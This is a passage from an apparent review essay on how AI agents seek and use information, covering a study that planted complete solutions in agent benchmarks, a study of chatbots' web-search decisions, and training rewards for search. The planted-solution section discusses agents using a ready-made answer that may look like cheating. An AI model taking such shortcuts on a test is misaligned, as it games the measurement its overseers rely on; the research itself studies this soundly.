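The clearest evidence that agents fail to use information comes from *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), which planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email and calendars, the agent could run a command documented as returning the complete solution to the task.

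Engländer and colleagues counted how often an agent saw that the solution existed, and how often the agent issued any command that referred to the solution. They ran each task ten times with gpt-oss-120b (August 2025), GLM-4.7 (December 2025) and a version of Command A Reasoning (August 2025) that they had trained further. The ranges cover the results for the three models.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which the agent used it |
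| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6% |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw in 97.5% of runs the documentation for a command that would give it a planted solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%. Without a planted solution, the model completed 40.5% of tasks, so calling the command once per task could have raised its success rate by almost 60 percentage points. With the solution available, it completed 43.1%.

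Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs agents ignore the solutions they discover, even with the best settings. This is too strong for Terminal-Bench. The version of Command A Reasoning tested there saw the solution in 80% of runs and used it in 50%, or about 63% of the runs in which it saw the solution.

An agent might also leave the solution alone because using it looks like cheating. The test counts commands, so it can't distinguish honesty from inattention. But if honesty were the main reason, more reasoning should probably have made agents use the solution less. Instead, on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. In AppWorld, it hardly ever used the solution at any setting, so honesty remains a possible explanation there.

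Instructions also helped, and agents used the solution most when their prompt required them to investigate every file they discovered before continuing. On Terminal-Bench, the prompt that worked best with planted solutions also worked best without them, so following up on what they find seems to help agents with ordinary tasks.

Engländer and colleagues report that agents that could only type commands used a solution they had seen roughly twice as often as agents that also had a dedicated tool for editing files. They suggest that an agent with an editing tool starts editing without first examining its surroundings. Adding the tool still raised the success rate in every comparison on SWE-Bench Verified.

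Without the editing tool, an agent can still edit files with typed commands, so removing the tool makes editing less convenient but doesn't prevent any result. The theory that removing an action can make information more valuable therefore predicts at most a small effect here, which would arise because a ready-made solution saves more work when editing is awkward. Habit seems a better explanation for most of the difference.

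Training also affects how agents treat unexpected information. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solution planted. The AppWorld version completed more tasks on a single attempt (44% vs. 35%) but used the solution less often (3.7% of runs vs. 6.3%). Given ten attempts at each task, it completed slightly fewer tasks at least once (66% vs. 69%). Narrow training seems to have taught it one good approach, which it repeated even after it failed.

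### Searching on behalf of real users

The planted solutions were artificial, and an agent might handle information differently in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They sent the opening messages of 1,000 conversations to a recent model from each company and let it decide whether to search the web. These models date from February to May 2026 and are among the newest in the studies discussed here.

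Given the same messages, the models made very different decisions about whether to search. When a model had chosen to search for information to answer a message, Amani and colleagues also had it answer that message again with search turned off. The table gives the average factuality of the answers, on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Messages for which it searched | Factuality with search | Same messages, search turned off | Messages for which it chose not to search |
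| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Searching made answers from three of the models more factual, and made Claude's slightly less factual but more complete. GPT-5.3-chat gained the most per search, 0.69 points, as one would expect if it searched only when a search would help most. But Grok-4.3 gained 0.51 points per search and searched on more than five times as many messages. Averaged over all 1,000 messages, searching added about 0.39 points for Grok and 0.10 for GPT. GPT-5.3-chat may therefore have skipped many searches that would have helped.

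Amani and colleagues conclude that models judge well when they don't need to search, because their answers scored highest on messages that required no search. But those messages could also have been easier. To find out, a researcher would have to make the models search for these messages too and see whether the answers improved. The scores are also rough, since the judge that produced them came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time.

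Some differences between models come from the written instructions companies give them. Amani and colleagues tested this by giving OpenAI models one another's instructions about when to search. The older model o4-mini searched for 634 of the messages under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 under its own and 169 under o4-mini's. Most of the gap between the two models remained when they had the same instructions, so it must come largely from their training.

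### What training rewards

*From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers train models to seek information and divides the skill into six parts: judging whether to search, expressing what is missing, deciding where to look, evaluating evidence, combining it with existing beliefs, and choosing what to do next. A model can improve at one of these without improving at the others. The Battleship captains, for example, asked better questions but still shot badly.

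The simplest training method, used for the search agent Search-R1, rewards a model only for a correct final answer. This reward doesn't distinguish a search that supplied the answer from one the model didn't need. Another method, CoBRA, compares the model's results on the same question with and without a tool, and rewards the model according to the difference. This comes close to training on the value of information.

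Other methods reward individual steps. StepSearch combines a reward for information gain with a penalty for redundant searches and a reward based on the answer. The reward for information gain resembles the bonus per bit that creates an inquiry drive in formal models. This training might therefore give a model some tendency to search for its own sake, although the penalty and the answer reward both work against that.

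Huang and colleagues identify predicting the benefit of a search as an open problem. A developer can measure afterwards whether a search helped, but the agent has to decide whether to search before it knows what it will find. Qwen3-8B's poor estimates of its own knowledge show how hard this can be.

### What the tests restrict

Nearly all the agents in these studies worked under some constraint. The table lists the main ones.

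| Test | Constraint on the agent | What the researchers varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battleship | 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots | Whether the model or a program chose the questions, shots and timing |
| Questions to a user | A price per question | The price and the stakes |
| Boxes, factual questions and data files | A discount for each check, search or run | The size of the discount |
| Tool selection | A price per tool, with read-only tools chosen in advance | The price and the quality of the ranking |
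| Medical conversations | A decision only about when to stop | The training method |
| Hidden faults | 100 steps | Whether the environment behaved as expected |
| Grid game | Energy and a limited number of steps | The size of the grid, the amount of noise and how often moves failed |
| Planted solutions | A fixed set of tools | The editing tool, the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the training |
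| Web search | Read-only search, with a written answer as the only output | Whether search was available, and the instructions |

Prices and budgets make information harder to get, but they don't stop an agent from using it. Read-only tools are a stricter limit, because an agent that can only search and answer depends on someone else to act. Even so, the researchers scored every answer as if someone would act on it.

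Only the grid game varied the chance that an action would take effect. Moves there failed at random, with a starting probability that ranged from 0 to 10% between games. In Battleship, a shot was certain to land where the captain aimed. None of the tests made the agent wait for approval after it had investigated, or removed any of its final options. The tests therefore never put an agent in the position of the sales assistant, which has to decide whether to open the log before it knows whether anyone will accept its repair.
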